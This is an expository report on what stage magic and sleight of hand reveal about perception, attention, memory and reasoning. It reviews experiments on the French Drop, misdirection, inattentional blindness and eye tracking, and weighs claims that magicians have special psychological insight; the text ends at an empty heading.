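# Magic and sleight of hand as evidence about the fallibility of perception and reasoning

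## How a magic trick works and what it could show about the mind

Conjuring, or stage magic, is a performing art in which magicians make an audience experience events it believes to be impossible. A coin vanishes from a closed fist, or a card that someone seemed to pick freely turns up in the magician's pocket. Spectators know they are watching tricks, but the tricks still work. Psychologists took an interest in this in the 1890s and again, on a larger scale, from 2008. Since then they have tracked spectators' eyes during tricks, tested the techniques magicians use to steer choices, and performed sleight of hand for animals.

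A spectator who loses track of a coin has made a mistake. Whether the mistake is evidence of a flaw in the human mind depends on where the spectator went wrong and what it would have taken to get it right.

### The false transfer of a coin

*A framework for using magic to study the mind* (Rensink and Kuhn, 2015) distinguishes a trick's *effect*, which is what the spectator consciously experiences, from its *method*, which is the magician's hidden means of producing that effect. Several methods can produce the same effect, and one method can produce many effects.

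In one magic trick, the effect is that a coin appears to pass from the performer's right hand to the left and then disappear. The method is to keep the coin in the right hand while pretending to put it in the left, a technique the French psychologist Alfred Binet described in *The Psychology of Prestidigitation* (1894).

A common version is the French Drop. The magician holds the coin at the fingertips of the right hand, with both hands open to show that they hold nothing else. The left hand reaches over as if to take the coin and covers it. The right hand then lets the coin fall into its own palm, hidden from view, while the left hand closes on nothing. The magician moves the hands apart, watches the left fist, waits a little, and opens it. In the performances that Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015) filmed for *Magically deceptive biological motion*, the movement took about 3.2 seconds, and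 the hands overlapped for about 0.9 seconds. According to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* (Camí and colleagues, 2020), some performers really transfer the coin the first time and fake the transfer only on the repeat, so that the false move resembles one the audience has just seen.

The spectator has several chances to catch this. One is to look at the right hand, but the left hand hides the coin as it falls. Cole and Millett (2023) point out in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* that even a person told to stare at that exact spot would not see the drop.

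Phillips and colleagues measured how much a magician's hand movements give away. They filmed an expert with over ten years of practice and a novice with a week's training, each performing false and genuine transfers with their faces out of view. Thirteen students then said which hand held the coin. They were right 74.2% of the time for the novice and 55.9% for the expert, where guessing would score 50%. In the first round the students saw the answer after every clip, but this did not measurably improve their accuracy. Motion sensor data suggested a reason. The expert's hand moved in much the same way in every performance, whether the transfer was false or genuine, while the novice's movements varied between performances and differed between the two kinds of transfer. Phillips and colleagues warn against generalising from one expert, but a spectator facing a performer like this one can learn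 very little by watching the hands.

A spectator can look at both hands while attending only to the left fist, where the coin is supposed to be. If the spectator attended to the right hand just after the hands part, they might notice that its fingers are a little too stiff for an empty hand.

The trick also relies on the limits of memory. When the fist opens, the spectator wants to replay the scene. The important clue is that nobody saw the coin after the hands met, but this is hard to remember because it is something that did not happen. The clue is plainer in a related sleight, the palm transfer. *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects* describes a genuine version in which viewers can see the coin fall from one hand into the other. A spectator who remembered the false version exactly would notice that they never saw the coin fall. Magicians make such recall harder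 by leaving time between the method and the effect. Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014), in *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, count this delay among the ways of making people forget.

Finally, the spectator can infer where the coin is. Coins don't vanish, so if the left hand is empty, the right hand is the obvious place to look. Most people make this inference when asked. Cole and Millett showed 480 people online a short video of the French Drop that ended as the magician opened the empty hand, and asked where the coin was. Only 21% chose the empty hand. When another 96 people saw a video that stopped before the hand opened, 25% chose that hand.

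These figures may understate how well the French Drop deceives, because asking viewers of a ten-second clip to choose between two answers invites suspicion. The students in the filmed-hands experiment tended to assume a deception even when the transfer was genuine. A trick can also produce a magical experience as well as a false belief. Beth and Ekroll (2015), in *The curious influence of timing on the magical experience*, lengthened the pause between a false transfer and the opening of the fist from 1 to 32 seconds. The strength of the magical experience fell by 38% on average, although the longer pause should not change what spectators believe about the coin's true location. So a person can work out where the coin must be and still experience a vanish. "Fooled" can refer to either the false belief or the experience, and an experiment that measures one may miss the other.

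Researchers disagree about what kind of error a false transfer causes. Kuhn and colleagues classify it as a reasoning error because the spectator misinterprets a feigned action, while Cole and Millett call it perceptual because the crucial event is out of sight. Both views seem partly right, since spectators can't see the drop but are fooled only if they take the closing of the left hand to mean that it holds a coin.

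### Misdirection, attention and force

*Misdirection* is anything that keeps spectators from noticing, remembering or working out the method. Magicians have often defined it more narrowly, as the deflection of attention. Kuhn and colleagues widened the definition and sorted misdirection techniques by whether they affect perception, memory or reasoning. Perception here includes both looking and attending, so the scheme covers the opportunities for misdirection in the coin trick.

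Crude distraction makes poor misdirection. In *Misdirection*, Kuhn, Kingori and Peeters Grietens imagine an assistant who rides a unicycle across the stage while the magician sneaks a rabbit into a hat. The audience would miss the method, and might well miss the rabbit's appearance too. If people notice that they were distracted, they attribute the rabbit to their own inattention and the trick no longer seems magical. Good misdirection therefore also depends on the audience misjudging how much they have taken in.

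Attention is *overt* when it moves with the eyes and *covert* when it shifts while the eyes stay still. A spectator can therefore stare at a magician's right hand while attending to the left. In *Experiencing the impossible*, Kuhn (2019) treats the everyday assumption that looking at something means seeing it as one of the false beliefs magicians rely on.

*Change blindness* is a failure to notice a change in a scene, usually one made during an interruption or distraction. In the Princess Card Trick, a spectator thinks of one card in a small group, and the magician then shows what appears to be the same group without that card. Every card in the second group is different, but spectators rarely compare the two groups.

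A *force* is a technique that fixes or biases the outcome of a choice the spectator believes is free. A magician who forces the seven of clubs can write it down beforehand as a prediction.

*Inattentional blindness* is a failure to report a visible but unexpected event while attending to something else. It is defined by what people report because someone who saw the event and immediately forgot it would give the same answer as someone who never saw it. The most famous demonstration, which did not involve magic, comes from *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999). Observers watched 75-second films of two three-player teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing its own basketball. They silently counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of its bounced and thrown passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman in a gorilla costume or, in other films,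 a woman with an open umbrella walked through the game, staying in view for five seconds. The observers then answered a series of questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen.

Of 192 observers, 46% missed the event. Some of the films were composites in which the players looked transparent, and these were harder to watch. In the films shot normally, with all the actors together, 33% missed it. Which team people followed made a large difference. Among those who made the simple count while watching the normal film with the gorilla, 42% noticed it when following the white team and 83% when following the black team. The gorilla was black, and Simons and Chabris concluded that people more easily notice an unexpected thing that resembles what they are attending to. Each of those two percentages comes from only twelve people,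 so the exact values mean little, but the difference was in the same direction across all 96 observers who saw a gorilla (27% for the white team and 58% for the black team). In an extra film, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of twelve observers missed it.

A spectator who is counting the picture cards in a deal has little attention left for the magician's other hand and can easily miss what it does. Magicians can make use of this, but psychologists still argue over what these misses reveal about perception.

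### From Binet to the revival of 2008

Binet worked at the Sorbonne with professional magicians, including Arnould and Raynaly. He photographed their hands with a chronophotograph, a new device that took about ten to fifteen pictures a second, and concluded that speed as well as precision hid their moves. He used a camera because, as he wrote, a photographic plate records every detail, whereas people miss some things in front of them and imagine others so strongly that they believe they see them.

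In the United States, Triplett's *The Psychology of Conjuring Deceptions* (1900) defined conjuring broadly as the performance of wonders "under pretense of other than ordinary human agency". In one of his experiments, merely suggesting an action made people see something that was not there. Interest in the subject then faded for most of a century, though Rensink and Kuhn note that it never quite disappeared.

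Two papers published in 2008 revived the scientific study of magic. Stephen Macknik, Susana Martinez-Conde and several well-known magicians published "Attention and awareness in stage magic" in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, and Gustav Kuhn, Alym Amlani and Ronald Rensink published "Towards a science of magic" in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Macknik and Martinez-Conde later wrote the popular book *Sleights of Mind*. By 2023, Cole and Millett had counted more than 150 papers. However, the work is spread thinly over many topics. The scoping review *Magic and cognition*, for example, includes only eight studies of visual perception.

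### Limit, flaw, or the cost of a good rule

People who write about magic and the mind tend to use mixed terms for spectators' mistakes. Kuhn speaks of errors, biases and limitations more or less interchangeably. Camí and colleagues argue instead that magicians exploit the strategies people use to cope with limited capacity and slow processing. It matters whether an error comes from a sensible strategy or is a plain blunder, because only the blunder gives anyone a reason to think differently in future. The question is which kind of error a successful trick produces. The three definitions below are specific to this report and narrower than ordinary usage.

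A *limit* is an error that the observer could not have avoided by making better use of their senses, attention, memory and time. Two stars very close together look like one to the naked eye. Someone who counts them as one has not been careless, and staring for longer will not help.

A *flaw* is an error that the observer could have avoided with the same resources by following a better rule. A driver stops at a crossroads, sees nobody and pulls out in front of a cyclist who was in the car's blind zone. *The illusion of absence* (Ekroll et al., 2021) links such accidents to a trick where a magician produces a coin from behind a thumb. In both cases people experience the space behind an object as empty, though they have no evidence either way. If the driver had time to lean forward and check, the error was a flaw, because checking first is a better rule and takes almost no extra effort.

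A *good-rule error* is a mistake that comes from following a rule that fails in rare cases but does better overall than its alternatives. For example, a neighbour sees a lamp on in the house opposite and concludes that someone is at home, but the family is abroad and the lamp is on a timer. Lit windows usually do mean that someone is at home, so anyone who stopped drawing that conclusion would be wrong far more often.

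"Better" here has to mean better over the whole range of cases the observer meets. If it meant better on one occasion, with hindsight, the last two definitions would be the same. Doubting the lamp would have given the right answer that evening but the wrong one on most others. Calling an error a flaw therefore requires knowing something about how often misleading cases occur. A magic show is a bad place to find out, because the magician chooses the misleading case on purpose.

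The spectator's mistake about the coin in the right palm could be explained in three ways. The left hand hides the drop from anyone in front of it, which looks like a limit on what the spectator could see. The spectator had enough information to suspect the right hand but perhaps never considered it, which looks like a flaw in reasoning. The spectator may also have relied on a reasonable assumption, since outside magic shows a hand that reaches for a coin and closes around it nearly always has the coin.

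## What magicians say about the mind, and Sleights of Mind

Magicians pass on a lot of advice that sounds like psychology, such as to look at the hand that seems to hold the coin, to cover a small movement with a big one, and never to repeat a trick for the same audience. The advice comes from performing, and researchers have tested only some of it. It could contain knowledge psychologists lack, or habits that survive because the tricks work even without them.

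*Sleights of Mind* (2010), by the neuroscientists Stephen Macknik and Susana Martinez-Conde with the writer Sandra Blakeslee, argues for the first possibility. In *Mind over Magic?* (2010), an excerpt from the book, they write that people have a "hardwired process of attention and awareness that is hackable", and that magicians hack it. They expect to find the same techniques in advertising, business negotiations and personal relationships.

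Their case rests partly on how reliably tricks work. PopMatters' *The Magician Inside Us All* quotes a passage in which they marvel that audiences fall for tricks night after night, despite knowing that they are watching tricks. They wish they could be as deft in the laboratory. They had made similar claims before. In *Attention and awareness in stage magic*, a paper with five performers among its seven authors, Macknik, King and colleagues (2008) wrote that magicians sometimes know more than neuroscientists do. According to Scientific American's *Magic and the Brain*, neuroscientists were "just beginning to catch up". Sanders, who reviewed the book favourably in *Book Review*, took its message to be that magicians are some of the most skilled neuroscientists.

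### The pickpocket and the reporter

A vivid example in the book comes from a 2007 symposium on magic and consciousness in Las Vegas. Apollo Robbins, a stage pickpocket, dared more than 200 scientists to catch him stealing from George Johnson, a New York Times science reporter he had brought up from the audience. Robbins patted Johnson's clothes, talked without a break, and handed back one object while reaching for the next. He took a pen, notes, a digital recorder, receipts, cash, a wallet and a watch, and held some of them up behind Johnson's head for everyone else to see. Johnson learned that his watch was gone when Robbins unstrapped it from his own wrist and gave it back.

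One of Macknik and Martinez-Conde's explanations for the thefts is that attention works like a spotlight, and the brain suppresses whatever lies around the lit area. One of Robbins's routines fits this well. He pulls a coin from someone's breast pocket and asks what year it is. The lettering is small, so the person reaches into the same pocket for their reading glasses and finds them missing. Robbins, who took the glasses while their owner was studying the coin, is now wearing them and offers them to the person. He calls the area he wants people to watch a *frame*, and says they rarely detect what he does outside it. With Johnson, he pressed his thumb into the reporter's palm as if leaving a coin there and told him to squeeze. Johnson thought he was holding the coin, but it was on his shoulder.

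A classic way to steal a watch starts with squeezing the wrist over the strap. According to Macknik and colleagues, the squeeze leaves a lingering sensation and makes the touch neurons in the skin and spinal cord less sensitive, so the victim still feels the watch after it is gone.

*Patter*, the magician's running commentary, is supposed to divide attention further. Robbins told Johnson one thing while his hands did two others, which, according to *Sleights of Mind*, gave Johnson at best a one-in-three chance of noticing a theft. Patter also starts people talking to themselves about what is happening, which Robbins says confuses them and slows their reactions.

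The last explanation concerns natural actions. Robbins made a pen vanish by leaving it behind his ear as he pretended to scratch. Teller, of the duo Penn & Teller, told the symposium that a movement without an obvious purpose attracts suspicion, but people look no further once they think they know what a movement is for. Macknik and colleagues attribute this to *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. When Teller lifts a glass to his lips, they argue, the spectator's mirror neurons simulate drinking, which leads the spectator to conclude that he drank. He may have moved something from his hand to his mouth instead.

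### Which explanations had evidence behind them

The idea that attention works like a spotlight has the most support. Macknik and Martinez-Conde had worked with the neuroscientist Jose-Manuel Alonso's group on recordings from the primary visual cortex, where the brain first processes a scene. During attention tasks, neurons responding to the attended place became more active, while those responding to its surroundings became less active. Both effects were stronger when the task was harder.

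*Sleights of Mind* infers from this that the harder spectators try to catch a magician, the less they see of the method. That goes beyond the recordings, because it assumes that a spectator who tries harder keeps attending to the place the magician chose. A suspicious spectator may try harder by watching something else. A theft also depends on more than attention, since Johnson could have saved his wallet by keeping a hand on it, however narrowly his attention was focused.

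Macknik and colleagues' explanation of the stolen watch is plausible, but they don't describe a test of it. The lingering sensation can't be the whole explanation, because nobody had squeezed the wrists of the scientists in the audience, and they too didn't notice the watch until Robbins was buckling it onto his own wrist. Johnson was also being touched on the shoulder, thigh and chest, which might have been enough to distract him. A fair test would be to squeeze the wrists of people who had nothing else to attend to, and then take their watches. The one-in-three figure for patter is also an illustration, not a measurement.

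The filmed coin transfers described earlier fit Teller's advice about natural actions, but they provide no evidence about mirror neurons. In those films, the expert's hand moved in much the same way whether the transfer was false or genuine.

The mirror-neuron claim was contested when the book appeared. Researchers had found such cells in macaque monkeys, and brain imaging suggested that humans have a similar system. According to *Learning to understand others' actions* (2010), it was "a matter of much debate" whether these cells enable an observer to infer what another individual intends. The paper argued that mirror neurons could arise through learned associations between seeing and performing actions and still help people understand actions.

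Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, objected that researchers used "action understanding" to mean several different things, including perceiving a movement, identifying its goal and working out the person's intention. She also found the relevant data sparse. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* (2023) adds that many findings locating mirror-neuron networks in people have not held up in meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Some reviewers still accept the older view. *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism* (2025), for example, credits mirror neurons with a role in understanding both actions and intentions. It is well established that monkeys have these cells, but their part in reading intentions remains unsettled. In the magic trick, people expect someone who raises a glass to drink from it, and that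 expectation can mislead them whichever neurons produce it.

Gustav Kuhn, who had helped start the rival "science of magic" in 2008, reviewed *Sleights of Mind* in 2011. He valued its interviews with magicians but thought many of its conclusions were speculative and rarely backed by evidence. He wrote that many of its concepts were psychological rather than neurobiological, and that the neuroscience often felt imposed. The mirror neurons seem a good example. Kuhn also complained that Macknik and Martinez-Conde claimed to have founded a field, "neuromagic", while ignoring a century of earlier research and publishing no magic-inspired experiments themselves. Some of the research they had overlooked was his own, so he had a stake in the matter. Macknik and Martinez-Conde did publish two such experiments later that year.

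### What magicians got right

In *Expertise in magicians*, Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025) use the term *insight hypothesis* for the claim that performing gives magicians special knowledge of how the mind works. The reasoning is that every show is an informal experiment. A magician who sees a move fail can change it, and the methods that succeed spread through books, conventions and mentors.

The weaker form of the claim is that magicians intuitively grasp some rules of thought and perception, and the stronger form is that they can understand spectators better than cognitive scientists do. Critics usually take the stronger wording from *Stronger misdirection in curved than in straight motion* (Otero-Millan, Macknik and colleagues, 2011). The original sentence says that this can happen "in specific instances", but Cole and Millett leave those words out when they quote it, as do Kuhn and colleagues.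 Some of their criticism therefore applies to a bolder claim than the paper made, though Macknik and Martinez-Conde had been less careful elsewhere.

The Princess Card Trick, in which every card changes but spectators notice only that the one they thought of is gone, is good historical evidence for the weaker form. The magic writer Stanyon had described it in print by 1905. When the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published their paper on change blindness in 1997, magicians had relied on people's failure to notice such changes for most of a century. But they knew it as something that worked with cards, and a performer could use the trick for a lifetime without suspecting that people also miss large changes in ordinary scenes.

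The rule against repeating a trick also holds up fairly well. Kuhn and colleagues cite experiments in which people got better at spotting the method on later viewings when the trick relied on inattentional blindness or false expectations. But some tricks still work when repeated, including those based on *amodal completion*, in which people experience the hidden part of an object as present. The rule is sound advice for many tricks, but it doesn't identify the exceptions.

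The best modern example comes from Robbins, who suspected that a hand moving in a curve draws attention away from a secret action better than a hand moving in a straight line. Otero-Millan and colleagues tracked people's eyes during a sleight of hand and found that he was right. The eyes can glide along with a moving object, which is called *smooth pursuit*, or jump from one point to another in *saccades*. The researchers suggested that the curve works better because the two kinds of hand movement engage these systems differently. Medical Xpress (2012) described the finding as probably the first in neuroscience that a magician had initiated.

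### Advice and predictions that failed

The other magic experiment that Macknik and Martinez-Conde published in 2011, *Social Misdirection Fails to Enhance a Magic Illusion* (Cui, Otero-Millan and colleagues), used film of the Las Vegas magician Mac King pretending to toss a coin from his right hand to his left. Nine observers pressed a button whenever they saw a coin fly across. They reported one 72.6% of the time in the first ten fake tosses and 52.4% of the time in the next forty, so repetition weakened the illusion but did not eliminate it. For real tosses, they reported a coin 93.5% of the time.

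In another experiment, with eight new observers, Cui and colleagues covered King's head in half of the trials to test whether seeing his face strengthened the illusion. It did not, and observers did not look at his face during the toss even when they could see it. The researchers concluded that social misdirection was redundant for this trick and might even weaken it.

This is weak evidence against magicians' insight, though it is often cited as such. Magicians commonly perform this vanish while looking at where the coin should be, not at the spectators. The research team, which included King, introduced the idea that raising his eyes to the viewer might help. The result therefore fits what magicians already did. Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016), in *Magic and Misdirection*, also objected that hiding a performer's face is not the real alternative to making eye contact. They showed 120 people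 a cups-and-balls routine, in which balls seem to move between cups, and found that social cues alone made people more likely to miss the method.

Teller fared worse in another cups-and-balls experiment, where his intuition about what a dropped ball would do proved wrong. For *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller's "Cups and Balls" magic trick* (Rieiro, Martinez-Conde and Macknik, 2013), he performed several versions of the sleight at the third cup, including one in which he dropped a ball. Martinez-Conde and Macknik, who had co-written *Sleights of Mind*, were by then treating magicians' intuitions as hypotheses to test.

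Cole and Millett ran the most direct tests of magicians' advice, using the French Drop. A standard textbook, *Modern Coin Magic*, tells performers to keep their eyes on the closed left hand. Magicians also say that moving the empty hand draws attention away from the coin. Teller had suggested that the hand pretending to take the coin should tense slightly, as a hand holding a coin does. Cole and Millett filmed the trick with and without each technique and asked viewers where the coin was. Forty-eight viewers saw each version, and the table gives the number who chose the empty hand.

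| What the films varied | With the recommended technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Magician's head visible, or covered | 9 | 9 |
| Magician looks at the empty hand, or at the coin hand | 12 | 14 |
| Only the empty hand moves, or both hands move equally | 11 | 9 |
| Only the empty hand moves, or only the coin hand moves | 13 | 12 |
| Empty hand tenses and snatches, or does not | 3 | 9 |
| The same, but the film stops before the hand opens | 11 | 13 |

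None of the differences was statistically significant. Across the six experiments, the French Drop fooled 59 of 288 viewers with the recommended techniques and 66 of 288 without them. The tense, snatching movement closely resembled the curved movement that Robbins had recommended, but it fooled fewer people in both experiments that tested it. A movement can evidently draw people's gaze without misleading them about where the coin is.

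The tests have their own weaknesses. Cole and Millett expected the trick to fool nearly everyone, so they deliberately made it less convincing by keeping the coin hand palm up and the empty hand palm down. They went too far, and every version fooled so few viewers that a technique that helps in a good performance might have had little measurable effect. The experiments also measured only what viewers believed about the coin. A magician's gaze might still make the vanish feel more magical, or stop someone in a theatre from studying the other hand. Cole and Millett have good evidence that these techniques are unnecessary in short films followed by a direct question, and weaker evidence about live shows.

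Robert Alexander and colleagues at the New York Institute of Technology (NYIT) also tested patter, in a 2026 *Scientific Reports* study of Three-Card Monte, a game in which a performer shuffles three face-down cards and challenges people to follow one of them. According to Popular Science's *All that magician chitchat?*, the study had three conditions, in which the performer told a story related to the cards, an unrelated story, or no story. The card viewers had to follow was red and had a visible water stain, which should have made it easy to track for anyone who noticed the stain. The researchers recorded viewers' eye movements and, according to NYIT's *Debunked* (2026), asked them to identify the red card.

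The stories made no reliable difference. *Magic and cognition* links the result to King's coin toss and suggests that talk and social cues may add little once the sleight of hand is good enough. Alexander's team acknowledged that their stories may have been too dull to distract anyone, and that patter may do more for a show's emotional effect than for its deceptions.

The study is only loosely relevant to the theft of Johnson's watch. While talking, Robbins asked Johnson questions, told him where to look and touched him, so Johnson had to respond, whereas a viewer of the card trick could ignore the story. The experiment counts against the general idea that constant talk uses up attention, but leaves open whether being questioned by a pickpocket does.

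The remaining evidence concerns how well magicians know their audiences. Kuhn and colleagues surveyed 197 magicians, who had performed for an average of 26.5 years, and 87 people who had never performed magic. The magicians were good at estimating how familiar the public is with various secret methods. Their estimates differed significantly from the public's own answers for only two methods, invisible thread and memorised cards, and the second difference may reflect a misunderstanding. To a magician, "memorised cards" means knowing the order of a whole deck, but other people may have been thinking of card counting in casinos. The magicians were less accurate about the public's tastes, overrating the popularity of parlour magic, which is performed for groups of about 50 to 100, and underrating that of stage acts based on sleight of hand.

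The magicians were bad at predicting how much a mind-reading trick would impress people. In the survey, they imagined a magician naming the number a spectator was thinking of, and rated from 0 to 100 how impressed the spectator would be. The spectator's choice ranged from 1 to 4 in the narrowest version to 1 to 10,000 or any number at all in the widest. The magicians expected the ratings to rise steeply as a lucky guess became less likely. In a 2023 study by Kuhn and others, viewers of a filmed version had given almost the same ratings whatever the range. The magicians' predictions were too low for the ranges of 4 and 10, about right for 100, and too high for anything larger.

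Kuhn and colleagues think spectators ignore the odds because they never suppose the magician is guessing. If a hidden technique reveals the number, it makes little difference whether there were four possibilities or ten thousand. The magicians did fail to predict this indifference to the odds, but the comparison probably exaggerates their error. They rated all six versions of an imaginary trick, which encouraged them to rank the versions against each other, while the viewers reacted to an actual performance.

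*Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights* (Wincza and Kuhn, 2025) tested three other common assumptions, including one about tricks that happen in the spectator's own hand. Kuhn and colleagues report that magicians misjudged how much using the spectator's hand matters to the experience.

### Knowing that a trick works and knowing why

Performing a routine is a good way for a magician to learn whether it works, but a poor way to learn which parts of it make it work. This helps explain many of these results.

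Studies of two forces suggest that magicians are better at predicting how often a force works than at explaining why. In a *placement force*, the magician puts a card where people are most likely to choose it. When Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn asked magicians how often this succeeds, their predictions were within a few percentage points of the actual rate. In a *criss-cross force*, a spectator cuts the deck and, after a pause, takes what seems to be the card at the cut but is really the original top card. Pailhès and Kuhn asked 91 magicians to rate eight factors that might explain its success, and the magicians rated the pause and the misdirection of attention highest. When the researchers varied these two factors in an experiment, neither made a difference.

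A magician who performs a placement force a hundred times can see how often it succeeds. But to learn whether the pause matters in a criss-cross force, a magician would have to leave it out for some spectators and compare the results. Few performers have a reason to do that when the trick already works. A useless step can therefore survive for generations, because every successful performance seems to confirm that it helps.

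The way magicians gather feedback makes this more likely. Those surveyed by Kuhn and colleagues relied on watching audience reactions more than on any other method, and seldom used questionnaires or focus groups. A performer can see that people gasped, and perhaps that someone stared at the wrong hand, but not what a silent spectator suspected. The magicians were still fairly satisfied with their use of feedback. They also considered psychological know-how less important to being a good magician than charisma and skill with people, so many of them may never have claimed the expertise that scientists credited them with. Jay Olson, a researcher who studies magic, writes in *Revealing the Psychology of Playing Card Magic* that magicians "rarely know why these principles work".

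Kuhn and colleagues reject the idea that magicians have particular insight into cognition, and Cole and Millett largely agree. *Magic and cognition* more cautiously finds that the evidence does not clearly support privileged psychological knowledge. This cautious view seems right. Magicians have found real effects before scientists did, and Robbins was right about the curve. But they have been much less reliable in explaining which part of a technique produces the effect, which is what a psychologist most needs to know.

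### Explanations that are part of the act

Researchers who rely on magicians' explanations face another problem, because magicians have professional reasons to mislead. Some performers now present their tricks as applied psychology. They claim to use subliminal suggestion or to read tiny changes in behaviour, when the real method is something like a hidden compartment. The false explanation is itself misdirection, since it keeps the audience from looking for the compartment.

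The British performer Derren Brown is Cole and Millett's main example. In one television show, he seemed to persuade ordinary people to rob a cash delivery van after several days of subtle hints, including the letters "KASH" on a presentation slide. Viewers cannot tell which parts of such a show describe a real method.

Psychologists can also be fooled. A 2015 review of magic research by Cyril Thomas and colleagues described a technique for forcing a king, attributed to Brown. The magician asks someone to think of "making" a mental picture of a card, and the last syllable of "making" is supposed to bring a king to mind. The reviewers suggested that Brown's methods might involve a new and subtler kind of *priming*, the influence of one stimulus on the response to a later one.

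Cole and Millett tested the idea by asking people either to "start thinking" of a high card or to "choose" one. Among 103 students who heard the request on film, 28% picked a king after hearing "thinking" and 21% after hearing "choose", a difference that chance could easily produce. In a second experiment, 600 people read the request, and the figures were 21% and 19%.

This failure is evidence against magicians' insight only if a magician believed the claim. If Brown used the technique in good faith, he was wrong about why people choose kings. If the story was part of the act, the experiment tested patter and is no evidence about what magicians know. Cole and Millett combine this result with their French Drop results to conclude that the evidence favours "no insight" by almost seven to one. That figure mixes advice magicians give one another with a claim that may never have been sincere.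 Advice in a manual for performers is a better test of insight, because the writer is not trying to fool an audience.

Magicians' sincere explanations can be wrong too. People tend to overestimate their control over events, and Cole and Millett suspect that magicians are especially prone to this because they do control so much of a performance. A performer who has looked at the empty hand during many successful vanishes will naturally think the look helped.

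Even the story of Johnson's watch involves a doubtful explanation. Macknik and colleagues write that Robbins picked Johnson at random from the crowd and took him for a scientist. Johnson wrote in *Sleights of Mind* (The New York Times, 2007) that Robbins claimed to have picked him because he had been nodding and making eye contact. Over dinner afterwards, Robbins also told Johnson that he hadn't noticed the name tag identifying him as a science writer. Johnson believed him, but added that everyone believes Robbins while he is stealing their wallet.

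## Eye-tracking experiments on missing the secret action

An eye tracker measures where people look far more precisely than a performer can judge from the stage. A camera films the viewer's eyes, and software calculates the direction of gaze. The viewer first looks at a series of points in known positions to calibrate the tracker. In *Blinded by magic*, Barnhart and Goldinger (2014) used a tracker that took 500 readings a second. They repeated the calibration until the average error was below half a degree of visual angle, about a quarter of the width of a thumb at arm's length.

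An eye tracker records when a viewer's gaze rests on one place (a *fixation*), when it jumps, and when the viewer blinks. People take in very little during a jump and nothing during a blink. They see fine detail only within a degree or two of the point of gaze, but they still detect movement well further out, so a viewer can see an object fall without looking directly at it.

Researchers infer covert attention by comparing the gaze record with what viewers report, because an eye tracker does not record it. Viewers who blink or look too far away during a secret action have little chance of seeing it. But if a viewer's eyes were open, steady and pointed close enough to see the action, missing it suggests that the magician misdirected the viewer's covert attention.

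### A cigarette dropped in full view

Kuhn and Tatler (2005), in *Magic and fixation*, were among the first to make this comparison with a magic trick. Kuhn, a magician and psychologist, performed the trick live for twenty people, one at a time. He put a cigarette in his mouth the wrong way round, went to light it, pretended to notice the mistake and reached up with his left hand to turn the cigarette. Meanwhile, his right hand dropped the lighter into his lap. He then looked at his right hand and raised it as if it still held the lighter, while lowering the cigarette in his left hand to just above the table. As he snapped the fingers of his right hand to show that the lighter had gone, he dropped the cigarette into his lap. Finally, he raised his left hand, snapped its fingers and showed that it was empty too.

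The cigarette fell in full view for 140 milliseconds, a pale bar about four degrees of visual angle long against a black jumper. Kuhn and Tatler had told ten of the viewers that a cigarette and lighter would disappear and that they should try to work out how. The other ten thought they had come to rate pictures. Only two of the informed viewers saw the cigarette drop, and none of the uninformed ones did. Kuhn then repeated the trick for the eighteen who had missed the drop, and all of them described the method correctly.

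The gaze recordings, usable for eighteen of the twenty people, ruled out some simple explanations for missing the drop. Nobody blinked during it. A few people's eyes jumped, but each jump began after the cigarette had started to fall, ended before it had finished and usually lasted less than 40 milliseconds. The viewers who missed the drop were looking an average of 19 degrees away from the cigarette, at the hand that supposedly held the lighter, at Kuhn's shoulder or at his face. The two who saw it were looking 18 and 21 degrees away. During the second performance the average distance was 16 degrees, and only four of the sixteen people with usable recordings looked straight at the falling cigarette. The other twelve saw it in their peripheral vision, one of them while looking 24 degrees away.

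Two successful viewers are too few to show that the direction of gaze makes no difference. The comparison between the two performances is better evidence, because most people looked at much the same places both times, yet missed the drop the first time and saw it the second. Their eyes could evidently pick up a falling cigarette at that distance. Presumably their attention had changed. By the second performance they knew that the cigarette would vanish, and some may already have guessed how. First-time viewers had no particular reason to attend to the left hand, and a general instruction to look for the method did not help most of those who received it.

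Kuhn, Tatler, Findlay and Cole published an experiment using a filmed version of the trick in 2008. *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic* (Barnhart, Costela and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 43% of viewers missed the drop this time. The cigarette was visible for 240 milliseconds in the film instead of 140, so the two experiments don't establish that misdirection is stronger in person, though it may well be. Viewers who saw the drop were again looking no closer to it when it happened than those who missed it. But afterwards they looked sooner at the hand that had held the cigarette, as if their attention had got there before their eyes.

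### Seeing the drop or working it out

Viewers who say they saw a cigarette fall may only have worked out that it must have fallen. Gustav Kuhn and John Findlay tested this in 2010 with a film in which a lighter vanished by the same method. They also made a version with the falling lighter digitally removed, so anyone who claimed to have seen it fall could only be inferring it. Barnhart and Goldinger report that nobody who watched the edited film said they had seen how the lighter vanished. When Kuhn and Findlay pressed them to guess, 40% correctly said the magician had dropped it.

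This suggests that people can tell a sighting from a guess and report the difference honestly. Oddly, though, none of the viewers who missed the drop in the unedited film guessed the method. If they had seen nothing, they should have guessed it about as often as the people whose film contained no drop. Perhaps the good guessers had caught a faint glimpse of the lighter, and the glimpse and the guess together led them to say they had seen the drop.

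Hergovich and Oberfichtner got less clear-cut answers from the 120 people who watched their cups-and-balls routine. In it, the performer lifts a cup and openly puts a large green ball inside. The ball is fully visible for at most 134 milliseconds. After the film, viewers explained how the ball had got there and said whether they had seen this or only suspected it. Of the 68 who gave the right explanation, 45 said they had seen it. Several of the others told the researchers that they had seen it too, but had thought the question was a trap. Four of the 52 who gave a wrong explanation also said they had seen what they described, such as signs of video editing or an accomplice's hand.

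### The magician's gaze

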